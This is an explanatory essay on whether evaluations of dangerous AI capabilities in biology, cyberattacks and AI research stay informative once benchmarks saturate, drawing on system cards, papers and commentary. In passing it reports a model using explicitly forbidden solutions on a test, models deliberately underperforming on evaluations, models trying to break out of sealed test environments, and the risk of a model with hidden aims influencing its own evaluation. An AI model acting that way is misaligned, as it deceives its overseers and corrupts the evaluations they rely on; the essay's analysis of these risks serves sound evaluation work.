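# Can the measurement of dangerous AI capabilities keep pace once existing tests are saturated?

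## What does it mean for a test of dangerous capability to be saturated?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. These evaluations usually cover biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and the automation of AI research. The models tested are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and code and can now also use software tools and carry out long tasks alone. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models before release, as do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Some evaluations are essentially written exams in virology or laboratory method, while others give the model access to a computer network and record whether it can break in. Many are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring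 rule, which allow models to be compared.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous only if it weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. The guide compares that path to a ladder. A would-be attacker already has some of the rungs (money, training, materials) and a model may supply others, so the same model can matter a great deal to a novice and hardly at all to a state laboratory, or the reverse. An evaluation therefore has to specify whom the model would help, and to do what.

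A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Someone therefore has to show that a model is still below it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies, nine of which used such thresholds. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is reached when a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools they had in 2021. The law has begun to use thresholds too. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model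 has not reached.

### From a failed test to a claim of safety

Evaluators can't safely test the dangerous act itself, so they pick easier tasks that lead up to it and see whether the model fails them. In *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an early 2025 article in Transformer, Lawrence Chan of METR says developers implicitly rely on low scores, because a model that does badly on a biology quiz will hardly help anyone build a bioweapon.

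The formal version of this reasoning is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and the railways routinely write them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for cyberattacks. It starts with the least sophisticated way a model could do serious damage, which is to raise a technically minded non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. It tests this scenario with "capture the flag" exercises, puzzles in which the player breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and compares the model's results with those of apprentices. If the model cannot raise a non-expert to the apprentices' level on the exercises, it presumably cannot do so in a real attack.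 And if it cannot enable the easiest attack, it is unlikely to enable harder ones.

The argument is a modus tollens. Any model that can do the dangerous task D can do the test task T. This model cannot do T, so it cannot do D. This is a rule-out, meaning evidence that a model is below a threshold. Evidence that a model is above the threshold is a rule-in. The rule-out assumes that T is a necessary step towards D, that the evaluators elicited the model's best performance, and that the test can still register higher scores.

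It is hard to establish that T is necessary, because an attacker may find a way round it. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) say that the red team, the experts who play the attacker and design the tasks, must be about as good as real users, and as the AI systems themselves, at thinking up strategies for doing harm. No team thinks of everything, so they require only that the team be "sufficiently competitive". They also require the model to stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or its developer modifies it.

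Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and extra computation. Poor elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws in one class. With better supporting software from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Clymer and colleagues consider training the model on demonstrations of the task to be the strongest check. If the model still fails, it probably can't do the task, at least with the strategies demonstrated.

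Even if a model fails every trial, there may be too few trials to conclude that it lacks the capability. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) treats the question as a statistical test of whether the model's true success rate is below some limit, and finds that several widely cited negative results rest on too few trials to support the policy claims based on them. Ten failures in ten independent attempts rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 26%. Ruling out a success rate of 1% at the same confidence takes 299 attempts with no successes.

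Room at the top means that the model fails enough of the test's tasks to place it below the line. This premise can stop holding even when the tasks are well chosen and the elicitation is thorough, because a better model may solve nearly all of them. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. By then the statement "this model cannot do T" is false, so the argument fails.

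Barnett and Thiergart would say that the argument never worked. They think evaluations establish only lower bounds on capability, because evaluators have no principled way to know that elicitation has succeeded, and a new technique may reveal abilities that earlier ones missed. This objection is serious for autonomous systems, which might use abilities that no tester has found or deliberately underperform in tests. They find the argument more convincing for misuse by people, because evaluators need only be better than the attackers at eliciting dangerous abilities, and can have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to versions of the model without safety training. Evaluations can therefore rule out misuse by amateurs more confidently than misuse by states. Saturation is a separate problem, because it defeats the argument even if we grant every assumption about tasks and elicitation.

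### Why a top score settles so little

A model needs to be able to do every necessary step to have a dangerous capability, but a full score on a test of some of those steps doesn't show that it has the capability. Similarly, a person who can't run a mile can't finish a marathon, but a person who can run a mile may or may not be able to finish one.

Passing the test is some evidence of danger. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is above the threshold, and that models above it fail the test only 2% of the time, while models below it fail half the time. A failure then lowers the chance of danger to about 0.4%, and a pass raises it to about 18%, which is informative but not conclusive. Once models have improved so much that 95% of those below the threshold also pass, a pass leaves the estimate at roughly 10%.

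In September 2026 Anthropic reported on a variant of its Claude Mythos 5.1 model that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. On a test of running influence campaigns, the variant scored within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic cautioned that the test appeared saturated and that it measured performance in simulation. OpenAI faced the reverse problem with its o3 model in 2025. It described one of its four biology tests as reaching saturation, and on the other three the model matched or beat human experts. OpenAI placed its models "on the cusp" of its high-risk threshold. The essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that these results hardly rule out the capability, and that OpenAI did not explain which results would have changed its mind.

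A model may get a full score because the test was too easy or because the model really is dangerous. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), an essay by a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, stresses the second possibility. Safety policies justify release partly by an upper bound on what a model can do, and if capabilities keep growing, eventually no correct measurement will yield a reassuring bound. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected developers to argue at first that their systems were unable to cause serious harm and later, as systems crossed capability thresholds, that the safeguards around them were sufficient. Saturation can bring that change forward, because a developer may lose the evidence of inability before the model becomes capable of such harm.

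### Three kinds of replacement

One remedy is a new absolute measure, which compares a model with a fixed standard rather than with other models. The standard could be a harder task, the hours a skilled person needs for a piece of work, or what people achieve without AI help. Such a measure would let evaluators rule out dangerous capabilities as they did before. The classic benchmark was text-only, short and easy to grade, and it covered work at which human experts beat the models. An essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, suggests that a test without any one of those features can still be hard, though it takes more time and money to make.

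A relative ranking of models is easier to produce than an absolute measurement, but it does not by itself establish what any model can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) statistically combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so that models too weak or too strong for one test can still be placed using others. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere had language models compare pairs of solutions to tasks that both of the models being ranked had solved. Supporting a safety claim with a ranking requires an anchor, which is a ranked model whose distance from the danger threshold is known from other evidence. The ranking is reassuring if the anchor was well below the threshold and the new model ranks barely above the anchor, but not if the gap between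 the two models is wide.

The remaining option is qualitative assessment, a judgement by experts or users in words or rough categories. It can address the threshold itself instead of a stand-in. Until early 2026, a model crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company, which a set of short tasks cannot capture. When Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached the scores that the company had set for a simple rule-out, Anthropic based its decision mainly on staff impressions and a survey of employees. But two months later, in its account of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called user reports "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable", and described the alternative of studying trends in scores as "highly noisy and backward-looking".

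### Why a few points near the ceiling are hard to read

Ranking models reliably by their scores on a saturated test takes many tasks, because the differences between the scores are small. Suppose that two models have true success rates of 99% and 97%, and that the test has 100 tasks. The standard error of the difference, the typical size of the gap that chance alone produces, is the square root of (0.97 × 0.03 + 0.99 × 0.01) / 100. That is almost two percentage points, about as large as the real difference, so the weaker model would match or beat the stronger one more than one time in five. To detect the difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real gap, an evaluator would need about 765 tasks per model.

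Noise is smaller near the ceiling than in the middle of the scale, but the visible effect of an improvement shrinks even more. Improving from 97% to 99% roughly triples the odds of success, from about 32 to 1 to 99 to 1. In the middle of the scale, the same gain takes a model from 50% to about 75%, which some 55 tasks are enough to detect. Running the old 100 tasks eight times only partly solves the problem, because it measures performance on those tasks precisely but gives little information about others of the same kind. Errors in the answer key also distort scores. If the key is wrong on two tasks in a hundred, a perfect model scores 98%, and a higher score is a sign of something other than ability.

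*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposed a numerical criterion for saturation. Earlier studies had mostly described saturation without one. The paper covers 60 text-only benchmarks, taken mostly from developers' own reports and widely cited papers. These benchmarks test general abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and coding, and are not a sample of dangerous capability evaluations. A benchmark is saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest it seems to allow. If the models bunch together well below that ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new generation of models may end.

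Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R. Their index, exp(−R²), runs from 0, when the gap is far larger than the noise, to 1, when the gap is negligible compared with the noise. They count saturation as high from 0.7 upwards. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of tasks with its square root, so a test of 100 tasks counts as if it had 10. Such a test has an index of 0.90, in the "very high" band, if the best score is 99% and the fifth-best is 97%. With 765 tasks and the same scores, the index is still about 0.75, although by the ordinary calculation that many tasks are enough to tell the two models apart.

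By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them very highly. "Nearly half" is a fair summary, but the figure depends on how the index treats test size. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of tasks, or ignored test size altogether, the benchmarks kept much the same order, but only about a fifth stayed in the same band. The index also takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which the leading models all get 40% can count as saturated. That is reasonable for choosing between models, but for safety a shared low score differs from a shared high one, because a test that every model fails may still support a rule-out even though it can't rank the models.

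Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those from the past two years. This trend was not statistically significant on its own. When all the properties were analyzed jointly, age and test size had the most consistent effects, with larger tests less saturated. Part of the size effect comes from how the index is calculated, because more tasks shrink the standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap. The practical advice to use larger tests still holds, since more tasks do separate models better.

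Keeping test questions private did not detectably protect benchmarks from saturation, though only 4 of the 60 studied were private, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Developers often assume that privacy helps, because a model cannot memorise answers it has never seen. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated work against a fixed style of question narrows the differences between models even without a leak. Benchmarks with open-ended answers fared no better than multiple-choice ones. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel call saturation on a benchmark with known flaws the worst case for regulators, because it creates false confidence that a question about capability is settled. Of the 60 benchmarks, 40 had documented problems, including wrong answers and overlap with training data.

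Expert curation did seem to help. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, and a few, including ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles, remained unsaturated despite long exposure. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the groups differed in age, and expert time is the most expensive part of making a test.

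## Have the tests for dangerous capabilities run out?

The benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues counted measure general abilities. For tests of dangerous capabilities, most of the evidence is in system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. Developers use "saturated" in these reports to mean two different things. On some tests, models score at or near 100%. On many others, models could still score higher, but they have passed the score below which the developer treated a capability as absent. Such a test may still rank models, but it can no longer rule out the capability.

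Many examples of the second condition come from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Even passing a rule-in evaluation is not decisive at Anthropic, because the chief executive and the official in charge of the safety policy weigh all the evidence together.

### AI research and autonomous work

Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research by giving it machine learning problems. Most came with an expert's reference solution, and for many, Anthropic also estimated how long a skilled person would need to reach the passing score.

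| Task | Result | Passing score | Human time for that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code for AI chips | 427× (190× with standard tools) | 100× | 1–8 hours |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 34× | 4× | 4–8 hours |
| Write software that helps a weaker model with a text-based task | 0.975 | 0.9 | 8 hours |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | 21.99 | 12 | 4 hours |
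| Forecast a time series, medium version (lower is better) | 5.76 | 5.8 | 8 hours |
| Forecast a time series, hard version (lower is better) | 5.86 | 5.3 | – |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, complex cases | 65.8% | 90% | 40 hours |
| Small research projects of the kind Anthropic's staff have done | 0.612 | 0.6 | – |

The speed-up in the first row depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6's best attempt made the code run 190 times faster, and its average was also above the threshold of 100. With an experimental scaffold, it reached 427 times. Anthropic had estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300. Changing the scaffold alone more than doubled the model's best measured speed-up, and nobody knows how much a better scaffold would add, which weakens any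 rule-out based on the standard one. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 had used explicitly forbidden solutions in two parts of a test of this kind, so a large speed-up isn't always legitimate.

A speed-up has no maximum, so a 427-fold speed-up is not a full score, and the task could still separate better models from worse ones even though its threshold was no longer useful. On the other tasks, Opus 4.6 passed every threshold that represented a day's work or less, though on the medium forecasting task it did so in only one trial. It failed the compiler task, whose threshold represented a full working week. Anthropic described the tests as saturated or close to it, and said it would stop using the first set.

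There was also direct evidence that a model could pass these tests without having the capability. Anthropic reviewed how its own staff used Opus 4.6 and found a significant number of real research tasks that the model had failed but that a junior researcher would have found straightforward. Later the same month, the company released Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it did not consider a frontier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that it crossed most of the same lines.

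A test can also be uninformative before it is saturated. The hard subset of SWE-bench Verified has 45 real programming problems that would each take an engineer more than an hour. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 of them on average, just under the cutoff of 22.5 and about as many as its predecessor. Akhtar and colleagues would call this stagnation. In any case, the cutoff was for a lower capability threshold, whose safeguards Anthropic had already adopted.

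The situation had not improved by July 2026, when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the autonomy tests were fully saturated and that he saw no sign of a fix. By September Anthropic was instead basing its judgement on whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's own progress for a sustained period, and whether the model could replace its researchers, especially senior ones. It answered no to both questions for Claude Mythos 5.1.

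The pace of progress cannot saturate, but it is hard to measure precisely. In November, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* cited an estimate that progress was running at 1.88 times its former pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. That interval includes the threshold of 2, so the estimate does not establish whether the threshold had been met. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold, which Mowshowitz disputed. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

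Longer tasks restored some headroom, but only briefly. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and reported, in a summary quoted by Mowshowitz, that it solved "a clear majority" of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. The model also nearly saturated a long task on which earlier models had managed between half and three quarters. In February, the 40-hour compiler task had still been too hard for the same company's best public model.

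### Biology

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers specialist knowledge of virology and how to troubleshoot experiments, with questions that combine text and images. In its hardest form, an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no wrong ones. Human experts average 22.1%. Anthropic used that average as its threshold, and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. In September, Anthropic reported 58% for Mythos 5.1.

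So more than 40 points of the scale are still unused, but the test cannot rule anything out. Scores in the unused part would show how far a model surpasses specialists, whereas a safety claim needs evidence that the model cannot give a novice the help a specialist could. Small differences between models' scores are also unreliable. After Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Claude Mythos 5 scored 59% and Claude Opus 5 scored 55%. With the old software, Opus 5 had scored 59% and Mythos 5 had scored 56%. Anthropic does not think these gaps reflect a real difference in dangerous capability.

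In two longer tests, the model has to design a complete route to acquiring a virus. A score below 50% counted as ruling out the dangerous capability, and a score above 80% as evidence that the model had it. On the first test, Anthropic reported the best of five attempts, which was 89% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 84.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 79% for Opus 4.6. Mythos 5.1 then scored 81%, even though it is far ahead of Sonnet 4.5 on the virology questions, so the longer test evidently no longer ranks models by ability. Noise or some peculiarity of the grading may be holding the scores down. Refusals may contribute too, since Anthropic found that even a version without safety training sometimes refused or underperformed on dangerous biology.

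All three tests measure whether a model can help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Their saturation matters little when a developer has already stopped trying to show that its models lack this capability. Anthropic, for example, assumes that its strongest models have it and restricts them accordingly. The remaining question is whether a model could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) also separates two levels, listing one group of biological evaluations for the "High" threshold and another for "Critical", the level above.

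In February Anthropic called its automated tests for the more advanced biological threats "largely saturated". Opus 4.6 was its first model to pass the rule-out line on all six tasks in a set of short tests of computational biology, the analysis of biological data by computer. The set still separated models, since Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 did not pass it. On questions about creative biological engineering, Opus 4.6 scored 60.3%, while people with doctorates in biology had scored 14% on a subset. Scores on these questions could still rise, but Anthropic did not know what score should count as a pass, and worried that it might not notice a model crossing an important threshold through a series of small rises.

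A more promising test comes from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. It gives the model a set of RNA sequences, each with a measured score, without explaining what the score measures. The model has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as highly as possible. The sequences are unpublished, so no model can have memorised them. Dyno had already given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic set two thresholds for a model's average performance, the 75th percentile of the human participants and the best participant. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower threshold on both parts, and on prediction it also beat the 90th percentile. One of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best human.

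The usual scores on this test had begun to cluster, so Anthropic changed its measures. It now also reports how well a model predicts the top 5% of sequences, and it reports the median quality of the model's designs instead of the quality of the best one. These figures separated recent models more clearly. The change took almost no effort and needed no new tasks, but it helps only with ranking models, because Anthropic has set no thresholds for the new figures. A good result on RNA is at most an early warning, since designing a sequence is only one of many steps.

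The biological test with the most room left for higher scores is also the least trustworthy. In it, a model must design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, and even the lower level of concern requires all ten. Taken at face value, this result clearly rules out even that level, but Anthropic plans to drop the test because the automatic grading may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would not.

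Most of the credible room for scores to rise is now in exercises that people grade. In one such exercise with Mythos 5.2, no team's report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to the system card, quoted by Mowshowitz. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

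### Cyberattacks

The older cyber tests are the clearest case of tests running out. Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of the capture-the-flag challenges in Cybench when it had 30 attempts at each. This scoring is lenient, because a model that succeeds on one attempt in ten has a 96% chance of at least one success in 30, so a nearly full score is compatible with frequent failure. Scoring single attempts would restore some room to measure improvement, but an attacker can often make 30 attempts too. On CyberGym, where the model has to reproduce known flaws in real software, Opus 4.6 scored 66% on a single attempt. Anthropic counted both tests as saturated, which is a loose use of the word for a score of 66%. Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyber risk that the tests were needed to rule out, but it could no longer use them to track progress, and it had seen the model show skills that they did not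 capture.

Specialists outside the big laboratories saturated public benchmarks about as quickly. In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quoted David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, as saying that its AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025, the company considered these benchmarks "totally saturated". Armadin sells attacks by AI agents as a testing service, so it has a commercial reason to find static tests inadequate, but the developers' own results support Slater's claim for the older challenges.

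Testers have responded by building test environments that more closely resemble real targets. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, released a benchmark in June 2026 whose tasks include running code on a remote machine, gaining higher privileges and reaching a restricted network. Slater wants future tests to also measure how much effort and money a long attack takes. Axios also reports that realistic testing is difficult because models have become better at trying to break out of the sealed environments in which testers run them.

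Some of the replacement tests are already saturated. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it in September 2026, according to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* reported that the company's previous flagship had scored 78.5%. Astra was also the first model OpenAI placed above its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which roughly means that a model can find unknown flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

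A perfect score on ExploitBench could not have established that, because the benchmark supplies flaws that are already known. Better evidence came from testing in which Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in attacks. In tests led by experts, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and built a working attack from them. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5.2 nearly saturated ExploitBench too, two months later, yet Anthropic maintained that the model was below its own higher cyber tier. That tier requires completely autonomous operations, with new attack methods and the ability to adapt and persist. The two companies define their thresholds differently and may both be right. But they reached opposite conclusions about models with nearly full scores on the same benchmark, so the scores can't have contributed much to either conclusion.

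Other cyber tests still distinguish between models:

- ExploitGym has 869 tasks, of which Mythos 5.2 solved 341, or 39%. Some of the tasks have no solution, so the real ceiling is lower than 869. CyScenarioBench also has room, although Mowshowitz notes substantial progress on it.
- Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark has 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives scores of 89.6% for Mythos 5.2 and 81.3% for Opus 5.5. With so many tasks, the standard error of the difference is only about 1.2 points, so the gap of 8.3 points is about seven times the typical effect of chance.
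- A newer Anthropic benchmark has 21 logic bugs, cases in which real software breaks a rule that it ought to follow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of them, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026).

The logic bugs also show how old material inflates a score. Anthropic asked the models about the bugs without showing them the code. Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs that had become public by the end of 2024, and at most one of the eleven later ones. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 one and Mythos 5.2 five. The models still rank in the same order, but Mythos 5.2's success rate falls from 71% to 56%. The lower figure is rough because it is based on only nine bugs.

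How hard the same 21 bugs were to find also depended on what the model knew at the start. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 by reviewing the code when it had to work out for itself which rule the software was breaking, and it found 20 when the researchers told it the rule. A developer that runs only the easier version would conclude that the test is saturated.

Another advantage of real software over prepared challenges is that nobody knows how many flaws it contains, so a count of new discoveries has no fixed ceiling. While looking for the 21 known bugs, the models found 316 others in the same old versions of the programs. Of these, 189 were already fixed or known, and Anthropic was reporting the remaining 127, according to Help Net Security. But the count is not a fixed standard, because it depends on which programs the testers choose and how many easy bugs earlier searches have removed.

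### Room at the top and claims of safety

Evaluators use the term "evals gap" for the shortfall between the tests that safety claims require and the tests that exist. Critics had pointed to such a shortfall before many of these tests were saturated. The 2025 essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticized reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its main complaint was that developers published strong results in biology and cyber but usually did not explain why these indicated safety. If that is right, harder tests alone would not have helped, because the reports lacked an argument connecting the scores to the conclusion that the models were safe.

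Mowshowitz made much the same objection to the Mythos 5.2 system card, and asked what results in biology or cyber would have changed Anthropic's mind. He still agreed with the company's decision on biology and thinks most such decisions turn out well.

Anthropic states a threshold for most individual tests and admits when a model has passed it, but it has sometimes moved these thresholds. In one trial, experts worked with a model's help to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical failures. Originally, an average below 4.5 failures out of 18 would have meant that Anthropic could no longer rule out the dangerous capability. After further analysis and advice from experts, Anthropic lowered that figure to 1.8 because it judged that real laboratory work is less forgiving. Opus 4.6's group averaged 6.6, which is above both thresholds, but the margin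 looks wider under the new one. Anthropic also disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tests the model. It saw little risk in this case but accepted that a model with hidden aims could use such an opening to influence its own evaluation.

Epoch AI's essay on building harder benchmarks, by contrast, implies that it is too early to say the tests have run out, and the autumn results give that view some support. On AutomationBench, a test of professional work, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% and its predecessor 18.1%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes software engineering and configuring computer systems, they scored 57.9% and 37.3%, as The Indian Express reported. Both tests leave plenty of room for higher scores and easily separate the two models.

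That room may not last. ARC-AGI was among the few old benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues found unsaturated, but OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9% on the third version, ARC-AGI-3, and 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. On ExploitBench, the last 21.5 points of room disappeared in a single generation of models.

The points a model fails to score also support a safety claim only if an attacker would need it to do the tasks it failed. This is plausible for designing a new pathogen, where one missing step can stop the work. In cyberattacks, however, the attacker can often choose the target. Mythos 5.2 failed 528 ExploitGym tasks, which would reassure the owners of similar systems if the model were generally unable to attack them, but someone looking for any way in could use the 341 it solved.

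## Can harder tests be built as fast as models improve?

New tests can replace saturated ones only if evaluators finish them before models can saturate them too. In early 2026 a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, predicted that evaluators would soon be too slow. The researcher expected that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the strongest models.

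### The argument that tests are running out

The researcher bases the prediction on how quickly models now saturate benchmarks. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was extremely hard for models in early 2024, but the researcher considers it saturated barely a year later. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, but the researcher says the strongest models could soon do all but about a dozen of the tasks reliably.

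Hard tests are also getting more expensive. GPQA cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics at the time. A human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks, now costs far more than that. For 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people per task, a baseline takes 3,200 hours of specialist work. The researcher estimates that this would cost over a million dollars, or more than $300 an hour, before the cost of designing the tasks. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed in another study, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the work would cost $480,000. At either rate, the cost would double if the tasks were twice as long.

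Money aside, tests take months to build, and models keep improving in the meantime. The researcher thinks trials with people are too slow to use as a substitute while new tests are being built.

The prediction covers only tests that exist by the end of 2026. Evaluators could still keep up in 2027 with tests made that year, so building time matters more to the argument than cost. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, on METR's original chart, the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months. At that pace, a test with tasks eight times as long as today's best model can complete would be saturated after three doublings, or a year. If the test took six months to build, evaluators would get six months of use from it. If models started to improve twice as fast, the test would be saturated in six months,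 on the day it was ready. To still get six months of use, evaluators would have to start with tasks 64 times as long as today's best model can complete.

It is realistic to assume that the pace of model improvement could double. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI for research.

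### Two replies from Epoch AI

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that only the classic format of short, text-only, easily graded tests has stopped challenging models, and that test-makers can make harder tests by dropping these features one at a time.

Tests that aren't restricted to text can take very little effort to build. Epoch AI's staff laid out the labelled pieces of an IKEA kit, gave models the manual, and asked at which step each piece was first used. The best models got about 40%, on a task that people can apparently do in well under half an hour. For longer tests, Epoch AI suggests software projects, such as writing a compiler as efficient as the ones in common use. For work that is hard to grade, it suggests borrowing judges from professions that already have them. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked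 AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions, and an academic conference or a law review could do something similar. Test-makers can also set problems that no human expert has solved.

It is unclear how long harder tests will remain useful. In May 2026 Epoch AI listed ARC-AGI among the visual tests that might still be worthwhile, but by September GPT-6 Astra had nearly saturated the third version of ARC-AGI. Claude Mythos scored 80% on a test of reasoning over very long texts, on which no earlier model had reached 40%.

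Tests used to support safety claims must also be hard for the right reason. Failing a test can rule out a dangerous capability only if an attacker would have to be able to do the task. Attacking a power grid doesn't require understanding a furniture manual, for example, so a model that fails to understand one isn't thereby shown to be incapable of the attack. Epoch AI's method will produce plenty of tests that models fail, but fewer where failure is reassuring. Long simulated attacks and plans that specialists grade are better candidates, but they are among the most expensive tests.

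Epoch AI's other reply is that good tests should become more valuable as they become more expensive. Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, and Tom Adamczewski, who builds new benchmarks there, make this case in an Epoch AI podcast. Adamczewski says that if every other benchmark were saturated, the one team with an unsaturated test would have something extremely valuable. Burnham would measure spending on benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue. He says GPQA was saturated in the winter of 2025, about two years after its release, and that it lasted that long because experts were paid to check one another's questions. To avoid wasting months on a new benchmark, he would try a few sample tasks on current models before building the rest.

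Burnham adds that even a test saturated on release is informative, because it shows how far models have come. But such a test gives only a lower bound on ability, and ruling out a dangerous capability requires an upper bound. It is also unclear who would pay for harder tests, since the public gets most of the benefit of knowing whether a model is dangerous, while the developer bears the delay. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, argue that competition pushes developers to keep testing short, and they simulate a market in which investment in new tests falls as the rewards for releasing models grow.

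### What money can't easily buy

Adamczewski's own benchmark, MirrorCode, shows how hard it is to make a test difficult enough for future models. The model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, though it can read the documentation and run the program. The programs can range from utilities of about a hundred lines to, in principle, systems of tens of millions of lines. Adamczewski intended the benchmark to be very hard, but models had saturated many of the early tasks before its release. The hardest task that models could definitely do was rebuilding a text converter of about 16,000 lines. He guesses that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI.

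The estimate is only a guess because MirrorCode has no human baselines. Omitting them removes one of the largest costs of a long test, but it means nobody knows what level of human ability a score corresponds to. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post urging METR to add longer tasks, said that baselines for two existing task collections had taken several researcher-years and were still incomplete. The commenter expected the difficulty of making tasks to grow exponentially.

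More staff would help up to a point. Adamczewski thinks three engineers would have made MirrorCode much faster to build, but he is unsure whether a team of 20 would gain as much by growing to 50 or 100.

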